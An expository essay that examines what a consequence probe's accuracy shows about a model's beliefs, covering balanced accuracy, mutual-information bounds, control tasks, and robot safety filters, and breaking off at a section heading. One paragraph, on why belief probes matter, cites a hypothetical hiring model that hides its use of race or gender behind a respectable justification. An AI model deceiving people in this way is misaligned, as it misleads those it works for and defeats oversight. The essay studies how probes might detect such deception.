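# What the Accuracy of a Consequence Probe Does and Does Not Show About a Model's Beliefs

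## What a consequence probe is and what its accuracy score counts

A consequence probe is a small classifier that predicts an outcome of an action, such as whether something will break, from the internal activations of a larger model. Engineers train it on cases with known outcomes, and its accuracy score is the share of new cases it predicts correctly. Because its input comes from inside the larger model, people are tempted to treat its output as that model's own belief about what will happen. Researchers disagree about when a high score justifies this. Most of their arguments come from work on language. According to *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method by Belinkov (2021), the first such studies, from 2015, looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word representations.

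### The model and the probe

A world model is a learned model, or part of one, that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small one from two parts. An encoder turns a camera image o into a list of 192 numbers z, and a predictor takes that list together with an action a and returns a guess at the next list:

z_t = enc(o_t),  ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

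A latent state is the vector of internal activations in which a model encodes a situation or a predicted future. To plan, the system runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor, measures the squared distance between each final latent state and the latent state of a goal image, and keeps the sequence with the smallest distance. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

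That calculation counts damage only to the extent that it moves the final latent state away from the goal. Engineers who want more protection add a classifier. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) defines failure as the set of latent states to which a learned function gives a negative value, and trains that function either along with the world model or afterwards. Only a function trained afterwards is a probe in the usual sense, because a probe is a separate, usually small model that learns to predict a labelled property from a latent state while the probed model stays fixed. The classifier in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) doesn't fit this definition. Training it also updates the whole world model so that the latent state separates safe from unsafe, and a good score is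 therefore partly a result of training the world model on the labels.

The information in the latent state limits how accurate a probe can be. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, any classifier must treat them alike. An encoder trained only to predict its own next output can discard information needed to tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

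The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the latent state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability of damage:

p = σ(w·z + b),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probe predicts damage when p exceeds one half, which happens when w·z + b is positive. A two-layer probe first computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), and applies the linear formula to the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error on labelled pairs of latent state and later outcome.

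In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a goal, the history so far and a candidate action, and recorded its activations at the end of the action text, before the action was executed. Then they executed the action in the simulator and recorded whether the agent held the target object, whether the object was in the receptacle named in the action, and whether it was hot, clean or cool. They fitted linear probes on 120 games, used 36 others to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights, and tested on games used in neither step. Splitting by game matters because neighbouring moments of one game look alike, so a probe tested on games from its training set could score well by memorizing them. Studies of world models use larger samples. For example, *Spectral-Target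 Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses 50,000 latent states for training and 5,000 for testing.

### What the score counts

Accuracy is the share of test cases the probe gets right. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. If 50 of 1,000 plans cause damage, the base rate is 5%, and a probe that always answers "safe" is right 950 times. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful cases and its accuracy on harmless cases, is only 50%, no better than guessing.

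| Probe | Right on 50 harmful plans | Right on 950 harmless plans | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 950 | 95% | 50% |
| Fallible but informative | 40 | 855 | 89.5% | 85% |

The useless probe scores higher than the informative one on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the informative probe higher, but it doesn't show how many of that probe's alarms are false, which an operator would notice at once. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are real.

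Even a balanced score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers compare such a score with the result of always guessing the most common label, or of probing simpler inputs or the same network with random weights. Guo and colleagues ran several baselines on a demanding subset of their test, where the same command leads to different outcomes at different moments of a game, so the answer cannot be determined from the command's wording alone.

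| Input to the linear probe | Object held (balanced accuracy) | Object in named receptacle (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the action | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Words of the goal, history and action | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Activations, random weights | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Activations, trained Qwen2.5-3B | 97.7% | 98.4% |

The gap between the last row and the others is large enough to rule out a few simple explanations. Training clearly put something into those activations that a linear probe can use. But the text baselines only count single words and adjacent word pairs. A more sophisticated method might well work out from the same history whether the agent holds the mug, so the table does not show that only the model could do this.

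### An arm and a vase

In a toy case, a robot arm reaches across a table, passing on the left or the right, and a vase stands on the left or the right. The four combinations are equally likely, and the vase breaks when the sides match. Let a be the arm's side and v the vase's side, each −1 for left and +1 for right, and suppose the latent state is just the pair (a, v). This state determines whether the vase will break, but it need not contain a number for damage.

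A linear probe predicts damage when w₁a + w₂v + b is positive. It classifies both damaging cases correctly only if w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0. It classifies both harmless cases correctly only if w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to 2b ≤ 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right. The rule "damage if a + v − 1 > 0" achieves this, misclassifying only the left-left collision. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 75%, whether plain or balanced. Ordinary training would not reach it, because the logistic regression that best fits the four cases, by symmetry, sets w₁, w₂ and b to zero and gives each case a damage probability of one half.

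A two-layer probe needs only two intermediate quantities, h₁ = ReLU(a + v − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(−a − v − 1), and the rule "damage if h₁ + h₂ > ½".

| Arm | Vase | h₁ | h₂ | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right (+1) | right (+1) | 1 | 0 | damage | damage |
| left (−1) | left (−1) | 0 | 1 | damage | damage |
| right (+1) | left (−1) | 0 | 0 | safe | safe |
| left (−1) | right (+1) | 0 | 0 | safe | safe |

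Switching from a linear probe to a two-layer probe raises the score from 75% to 100% without changing the latent state. Researchers call a property decodable when some stated class of probes can predict it from the latent state. The class has to be stated because two-layer probes can decode damage here but linear ones can't.

Researchers commenting on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an Alignment Forum post, discuss real language models in which linear probes do recover either-or combinations of two features, even features as unrelated as whether a statement is true and whether "banana" appears in it. One commenter suggests that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a linear probe can detect the difference. If so, a linear damage probe could succeed even if the model never computed damage for any purpose.

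### Four explanations of a high score

Suppose a damage probe on a real planner reaches 98% balanced accuracy. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of three ways such a score can mislead. With the explanation researchers hope for, that makes four possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same probe.

The hoped-for reading is that the model represents the outcome and uses it, meaning that the information affects what the model outputs or does. In the toy case, some part of the system would compute the product a·v, and the planner would drop plans for which it equals +1. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in a simulated world where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. When an object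 glided freely, a linear probe could recover much of the information about its drag from the latent state, and the glides the model forecast got shorter as drag increased, at 1.04 times the true rate.

A model may also encode the outcome without using it. The arm's latent state might encode a·v in an easily readable form while the planner uses only distance to the goal. Tan and colleagues found a partial case of this with mass. Extra training targets raised the readout score for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. However, the forecast effect of a push came to depend on mass only 0.23 times as strongly as in the simulator, and the forecasts got no more accurate. The opposite mismatch also occurred. Where contact dominated the motion, drag was hard to read from the same kind of model whose glide forecasts varied with drag, so a low score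 is weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, its consequence probes still scored near-perfectly, but it finished only 60.4% of unseen games. Their training method raised that to 91.8%, while the probe's score for "object held" went from 98.8% to 98.4%. Because a model can lose a game for many reasons, such as wandering in circles, they also tested single decisions. They used 812 pairs, each with the same situation and two goals that call for different actions. The model fine-tuned on demonstrations got both right in 19.5% of pairs. The probe's score barely changed between the two training methods even though the model's behaviour changed a lot, so the score cannot be measuring how well the model acts on consequences.

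The probe may also have computed the outcome itself from other information the model stores, as the two-layer probe does with the arm and the vase. This probably also happened with a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that two-layer probes recovered the colour of each tile from the network's activations far better than linear probes did, whereas on a randomised copy of the network the extra layer hardly helped. This suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes linear probes for whether a disc is "mine or yours" rather than "black or white". At the last layer probed, the linear probe for colour scored 74.4% and the two-layer probe 98.3%, but a linear probe for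 mine or yours scored 99.5%. A disc's colour follows from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, just as damage follows from two sides. The network did store the board state, but as mine or yours, and the two-layer probe was most likely converting that into black or white.

Probe scores for world models are ambiguous in the same way. In a task where an agent pushes a block, Maes and colleagues' linear probe predicted the block's angle with a correlation of 0.902, and their probe with more layers reached 0.990. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring* treats better performance by the more complex probe as a sign of an "entangled" encoding, but it could equally be a sign that the probe itself computes more of the answer.

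Finally, the probe may detect something that merely accompanies the outcome in the dataset. Suppose the vase stood on the right in 95% of the recorded trials. A probe that uses only the arm's position and predicts the outcome whenever the arm passes on the right would score 95% on those trials, but 50% if the vase stood on each side equally often. *False Sense of Security* (2025) documents a similar drop in probes that detect harmful requests to language models. These probes classify inputs, not consequences, but consequence probes can fail in the same way. One of the probes scored 98.8% on data like its training data. On new datasets, it classified 90.6% of harmless requests correctly but only 7.5% of harmful ones. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is about 49%, which is no better than chance.

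### Why people want the score to reveal belief

These distinctions matter because people usually want more from a probe than a warning. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which asks when a language model's internal state counts as a belief, gives several reasons to measure beliefs: to predict what a model will do, to check that its stated reasons are its real ones, and to catch it deceiving. Its example is a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire, and gives a respectable justification when the decision actually depended on race or gender. A planner that describes a route as harmless raises the same worry. In such cases people want to use the probe as a reporter, taking its output as the model's own answer to a question about the world. Belinkov's review shows why accuracy alone cannot justify this use. Researchers train the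 model first and the probe later, on a different task, and nothing in the second step checks whether the model uses the information the probe found.

There are four views of what the accuracy score shows. On the first, accuracy measures the mutual information between the latent state and the outcome, which is the number of bits by which knowing the latent state reduces uncertainty about the outcome. On the second, only accuracy above what the probe could have learned alone counts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) estimates that baseline by training the probe to memorise random labels. On the third, only intervention, which means changing the latent state and observing what the model then does, can show what the model uses. On the fourth, a belief must guide the model and be capable of being wrong, so a probe that always tracks the truth may have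 found something other than a belief.

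## The view that accuracy measures information in the latent state

A probe's only input on a new case is the latent state, so a probe that predicts damage well must be getting information about damage from that state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) builds on this observation by defining probing as estimating the mutual information between the latent state and the label. The paper probes language models for grammar, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but its mathematics works for any label, including damage.

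### From a probe's errors to bits

Let T be the outcome and R the latent state. The entropy H(T) measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone looks at the latent state:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

An outcome that occurs half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin toss. One that occurs 5% of the time has an entropy of 0.286 bits. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has seen the latent state and knows the true probability of each outcome given that state. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

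I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

With the robot arm and the vase, damage occurs in two of the four equally likely combinations, so H(T) is 1 bit. The latent state (a, v) determines whether the vase breaks, so H(T|R) is 0 and I(T;R) is 1 bit. That information is available only from a and v together. Someone who knows only the arm's side still faces even odds of damage, so I(T;a) is 0.

For a real model nobody knows the true probabilities p(t|r), so nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly. A probe supplies guesses q(t|r), and researchers can measure how good the guesses are. Its cross-entropy H_q(T|R) is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over test cases, where t is what actually happened. A case costs the probe 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, and 6.6 bits if it gave it 1%. The average splits into two parts:

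H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T|R), and therefore

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

The gap between the two sides is exactly the divergence. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives the tightest bound, whatever its size, and Pimentel and colleagues reject the common advice to keep probes simple. For each estimate they trained 50 networks of varying depth and width and kept the one that did best on validation data. A large probe gains nothing here by memorizing its training set, because the cross-entropy comes from new cases. Memorizing only makes the bound looser. (With a finite test set the bound is itself an estimate, and can come out a little too high.)

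The arm and vase example shows how loose the bound can be. The latent state fully determines whether damage occurs and contains 1 bit of information about it. The best-fitting linear probe gives every case a damage probability of one half, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and its lower bound on the information is 0 bits. The two-layer probe gets every case right, and its bound approaches 1 bit as its confidence grows. A researcher who tried only the linear probe would find none of this information, so a low score doesn't prove that the information is absent.

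### Learning the task and encoding the outcome

Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a good enough probe can learn to predict a linguistic property from a representation if and only if the representation contains information about that property. They also see nothing wrong with a probe that memorizes, since knowing a language partly means remembering words. This conflicts with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure, which penalizes a probe for doing well on random labels.

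A reply came the same year. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same equation:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

They point out that a low cross-entropy can come either from a latent state rich in information or from a small divergence, which means that the probe has learned the task well. They conclude that the dichotomy is valid after all.

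The algebra is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If the latent state had no information about T, so that I(T;R) were zero, the cross-entropy could not fall below H(T) however well the probe learned. The divergence can still mislead researchers who compare models. Suppose one model's latent state is (a, v) and another's is (a, a·v). Both contain 1 bit about damage, but a linear probe recovers 0 bits from the first and 1 bit from the second. The difference is entirely probe error, and an engineer choosing between the two models could easily mistake a difference in how the information is encoded for a difference in how much there is.

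Neither side's equation has a term for whether the model or the probe did the computing. When the two-layer probe combines a and v into a prediction about the vase, the latent state contains the information and the probe computes the answer from it. Pimentel and colleagues' definition measures only that information, so it sets Hewitt and Liang's question aside more than it answers it.

### Nothing beyond the input

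A general theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what any computation can do for information. For every function c,

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R))

Anyone who has R can calculate c(R), so c(R) can contain less information about the outcome than R does, but not more.

A probe's yes-or-no answers are a function of the latent state, so the information in them is another lower bound on I(T;R), and anyone with a table of hits and misses can calculate it. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, of which 50 cause damage, the answers of the probe that always says "safe" contain 0 bits because they never vary. The answers of the fallible but informative probe contain about 0.089 of the possible 0.286 bits, or 31%, so it scores higher on this measure, as it should.

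*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that give wrong answers. If a probe's output contains more information about the correct value than the model's own answer does, then that information was available inside the model but did not reach the answer. A lower bound on I(T;R) is enough to establish this. But the result shows only that the model had the inputs needed to compute the correct value. A two-layer probe on the state (a, v) would pass this test even if the planner never calculated damage.

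The awkward consequence concerns the latent state itself, which a model calculates from its input. Call the input S. By the inequality, the latent state can't contain more information about the outcome than S does. If different inputs always produce different latent states, it can't contain less either, because a function exists that turns each latent state back into its input:

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;enc(S)) ≥ I(T;enc⁻¹(enc(S))) = I(T;S)

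Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences produce different states. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence would be very unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that this holds for the usual kind of language model, which predicts text from left to right. If the starting weights are random and the activation functions are smooth, the probability that two different prompts yield the same vector at the last position is zero, before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors from 100,000 prompts and found no match, and wrote an algorithm that recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without an error. They conclude that if a probe fails,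 "it is not because the information is missing". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from these vectors to the model's output probabilities.

The theorem covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones. In Guo and colleagues' household-task experiment, a linear probe for "object held" did far better on the trained model than on the same model with random weights. By the theorem, both sets of activations contain all the information about the outcome that is in the text, so training greatly improved the probe's performance without changing the mutual information.

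Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in a sentence's embeddings is "nonsensical" because the answer is known beforehand, and that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the representation. Likewise, a high score for predicting damage can't show that a planner has worked anything out, since a plain recording of its input would contain at least as much information about what will happen.

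The case is less clear for world models that take in camera images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave models of images and sound as an open problem, and an encoder that compresses a picture into a short vector may well merge pictures that differ. In their simulation of a robot finger pushing objects, Tan and colleagues measured both what could be recovered from the raw sensor streams and what a linear probe could read from the model. A network trained directly on images, touch and finger position recovered an object's stiffness with a score of 0.78 out of 1. The linear probe scored −0.01, no better than guessing, on a world model that received the touch signal as input but did not have to predict it. When the researchers also made the model predict touch, the score rose to 0.50, and a model that predicted touch without ever receiving it still got 0.43. As Tan and colleagues warn, even the score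 of −0.01 does not show that the encoder discarded stiffness, which it may have stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Control functions and gain

If the total amount of information says little about a model, a comparison might say more. Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the latent state with a deliberately impoverished version of it. A control function c strips something out, and the gain is the information that goes missing:

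G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

In their experiments, R was a word's vector from BERT, an early Google language model whose vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. The control replaced it with a vector from fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. The gain should then measure the information that context adds to BERT's vectors. They ran the comparison in eleven languages on two tasks: identifying a word's part of speech and identifying the grammatical relation between two words (dependency labelling). The results for English and Turkish, in bits, show the range.

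| Task | Uncertainty at the start | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT did better than the control on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, but its largest gain was 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors contain little more information about syntax than a simple baseline does.

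The 12% is a share of the initial uncertainty, most of which the individual words already remove. In English, fastText left one bit of uncertainty, and BERT removed more than half of it. The gain also depends on the control. With a cruder control that identifies each word only by an arbitrary code, the largest gain on dependency labels was 33.7%, in Tamil.

The negative figure for Turkish points to a problem with the method, because the data-processing inequality rules out a negative true gain. Researchers estimate the gain by subtracting one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each includes its own probe's error. The estimate is too low if the probe on BERT's vectors has the larger error, and too high if the probe on the control does. The estimated gain is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound, though that guarantee is the main attraction of the approach. Zhu and Rudzicz show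 that Hewitt and Liang's random-label baseline has nearly the same error when measured in cross-entropy. But when they ranked over 10,000 probe settings by both criteria, the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly.

A control is still useful for damage probes because it can expose a lopsided dataset. In the dataset where the vase stood on the right in 95% of the trials, if the arm passed on each side equally often, the full latent state still gives 1 bit of information about damage. A control function that keeps only the arm's side gives 0.714 bits, so including the vase's position adds only 0.286 bits. An engineer could tell from these numbers that a probe could do well on this data while ignoring the vase.

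Gain does nothing to separate a trained network from a random one, however, and a year later two of its inventors went back to the definition. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, trace the awkward results to an assumption in the definition of mutual information, which describes what someone could extract who already knew the true probabilities. A probe has to learn them from examples. They therefore measure how much the latent state helps a learner that starts out ignorant of the task and has seen a dataset d_N of N labelled cases:

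I_θ(R→T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies of the learner's own predictions. Without data, the quantity is zero. With unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, it approaches ordinary mutual information. With limited data, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so an encoder can add information in this sense by making the outcome quicker to learn. The quantity can also be negative. With very few English examples, using BERT's vectors to predict dependency labels gave worse predictions than ignoring the vectors, because the learner overfitted. A drawback of the revision is that the result depends on the size of the dataset and on the learner. Usable information, the amount a stated class of predictors can extract, also depends on the learner.

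### Overheating wax

The limit set by the input matters in robotics because a sensor can miss the quantity that makes an action dangerous. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied this problem in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, first posted in October 2025. In one experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must keep the wax from getting too hot. An infrared camera shows the heat directly, while an ordinary colour camera shows only what the wax looks like. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images. In each model they built a safety filter, a controller that takes over when it predicts danger, and which in this case should lift the pan.

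To measure how much a camera image reveals about safety, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's encoding of a single image and used the probe's cross-entropy to bound the information. They then divided by H(T), so that a value of 1 would mean the image fully determines safety. For the colour camera, the probe's accuracy was 0.870, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.626, which a probe could get by correctly classifying every safe image and only a quarter of the dangerous ones. The normalised information was 0.221. In 20 trials, the filter built on colour images failed to lift the pan 85% of the time.

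Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy argue that information separates good sensors from bad ones more clearly than accuracy does. Their simulated version of the task, in which a vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot region, gave these scores:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.864 | 0.738 | 0.182 |
| Infrared image | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.909 |
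| Both | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.903 |

All three measures rank the colour camera last, so the information score doesn't change that conclusion, but it makes the shortfall much more obvious. The slight fall from 0.909 to 0.903 when the probe gets both images must be estimation error, since an extra input can't reduce the true information.

The simulation also shows that a filter can keep a vehicle in danger when the sensor misses that danger. The researchers drew the colour images so that an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the hot region. The filter trained on those images learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where it kept overheating but never looked burnt. The filter that also had infrared images drove the vehicle out of the region.

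With the real wax, the colour-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, so its filter learned to avoid the one action that would have helped. The researchers then trained a third model, which received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its image encoding had a normalised information of 0.15, no better than before, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

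The filter improved much more than the published information figure did, partly because that figure came from a probe that read one encoded image at a time. The filter acts on a latent state that the model updates with every new image and action, which can therefore reflect how long the pan has been over the plate. A classifier on this latent state had an F1 score (where 1 means no errors) of 0.921 in the colour-only model and 0.955 in the model trained to reconstruct heat. When the models had to forecast 16 steps ahead, the scores were 0.899 and 0.943.

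But the pure information view would fail even with a probe on the full latent state. Both models received the same kind of colour images, and by the data-processing inequality neither could contain more information about the heat than those images and the robot's actions did. Training on infrared images changed how much of that information the network kept, or how accessibly it stored it, much as predicting touch did for stiffness in Tan and colleagues' simulation. The sensor's limits still affected the timing. The filter with live infrared images stepped in just before the wax got too hot, while the filter trained to reconstruct heat stepped in at widely scattered temperatures, often far too early.

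### Spilled rice

The wax is an example of what Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call an estimation gap, in which current observations don't reveal a quantity that safety depends on. Their other experiment is about a prediction gap, in which a failure is obvious once it happens but observations give too little warning of it. In that experiment, a robot handles an opaque bottle that may contain rice. A spill would be visible on any camera, but images taken before it don't show whether the bottle contains anything. A touch sensor in the gripper gives some indication.

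The present latent state can contain a lot of information about whether rice is being spilled now, even when that state and a planned action together contain little about whether rice will be spilled a second later. A consequence probe is supposed to measure the information about the later spill. If its test set consists mostly of moments when the spill is already in view, its score will largely reflect information about the current one.

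The researchers dealt with this gap by making the robot more cautious. For each short sequence of planned movements, the world model predicts what will follow, and a classifier gives each predicted moment a probability of a spill. If the highest probability stays below a threshold, the robot goes ahead; otherwise it holds still. The researchers set the threshold by conformal calibration. They took movements that had caused spills, noted the highest probability the classifier had given each one, and chose a threshold that would let through at most 12% of such movements, provided that new trials resemble the old ones. The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 with the camera alone, so a robot using only the camera has to stop whenever the predicted risk of a spill reaches 2%. The guarantee limits missed spills but not false alarms, so a robot that never moved would also satisfy it.

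A forecast can fail even when no sensor data is missing. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) took a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, and let the controller plan with the true simulator instead of a learned model. They then added noise to the simulator's predicted transitions. Linear and nonlinear probes still recovered the cart's current state perfectly, because the noise didn't affect how the present was encoded, but the controller's reward fell as the noise grew. To detect this kind of fault, researchers would have to run the probe on the model's predicted latent states and compare the probe's outputs with what then happens.

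## The view that accuracy counts only above what the probe could learn alone

Mutual information measures what the latent state contains, however hard it is to extract. A probe that computes the damage prediction itself therefore gets the same credit as one that reads a finished prediction from the state. The second view tries to subtract the accuracy that comes from the probe. Its best-known method comes from Hewitt and Liang, who compare probes to craftspeople because the result depends on the worker's skill as well as the material.

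### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang worked on part-of-speech tagging. A probe gets the vector for one word in a sentence and must predict one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector could learn each word's usual tag and score well even if the vectors contained nothing else about grammar.

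A control task measures how well a probe can learn such a list:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Dog" might become a past-tense verb.
2. Give every occurrence of that word the drawn tag, in the training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design, on the same vectors, to predict these tags.
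4. Test it on held-out sentences and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real tags.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The language model can't have learned the drawn tags, because they are random. The probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag, which works because a word always gets the same one. The probe has to guess the tag of any test word that never occurred in training, so the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses.

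Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that give each word a vector depending on its sentence. These are the results for the first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come entirely from its greater capacity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on real sentences and 93.0% on a control with arbitrary rules such as "always attach this word to the last word of the sentence". But the simplest probe scored only 89.0% on the real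 task, so Hewitt and Liang accept that using a nonlinear probe may sometimes be justified despite its low selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at individual errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural name instead of a singular one. The linear probe did so much less often. They suspect that the nonlinear probe picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them, much as the two-layer damage probe combines the arm's side with the vase's side.

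Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The table shows results for linear probes on both layers and on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors as input.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
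| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is slightly less accurate than one on the first and hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. But the random tags are harder to learn from the second layer, which suggests that its vectors make individual words harder to recognize. If so, the probe must get its 96.6% accuracy from something closer to grammar. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

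### What the random labels measure

Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. A lookup table is enough because a control task always gives a word the same tag, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real English. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. In their view, the result for ELMo's second layer shows only that the information there may be more accessible.

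Defenders of selectivity need little more than that last remark, since they want to measure accessibility. The complaint about memorizing is more serious for damage probes, because any good predictor of damage needs a memorized list too, including that glass breaks and rubber doesn't.

In practice the two camps recommend similar probes. Zhu and Rudzicz found that smaller probes generally did better on both selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' information gain, and that a small penalty on large weights helped on both. The two criteria agree only on these rules of thumb, since their rankings of individual probe settings correlated weakly.

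Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a deeper problem with random labels. If random labels isolate the probe's own ability, a probe should learn them equally well from any vectors. They tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which puts trained vectors in front of the input and has GPT-2 itself produce the tag.

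| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Every method did much worse on the random tags when the network's weights were random, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. The two kinds of baseline also give opposite results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, which should mean that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least.

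In the arm and vase example, there is very little to memorize. The control task treats the four combinations of sides as the "words" and gives each a random damage label. There are 16 possible labellings, and a two-layer probe with enough units can learn all of them, so its selectivity is 100 − 100 = 0 even though it classifies every real case correctly. The best linear rule fits 14 of the 16 perfectly and gets three of four cases right in the other two, an average of 96.9%. On the real labels it gets 75%, so its selectivity is −21.9 points. If the model supplies the product a·v, the linear probe gets 100% on the real labels and its selectivity rises to 3.1. That is an improvement, but selectivity stays close to zero because memorizing four cases is as easy as learning the rule. A control task can distinguish memorizing from learning the rule only when there are many cases and the rule is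 short.

### How researchers use control tasks now

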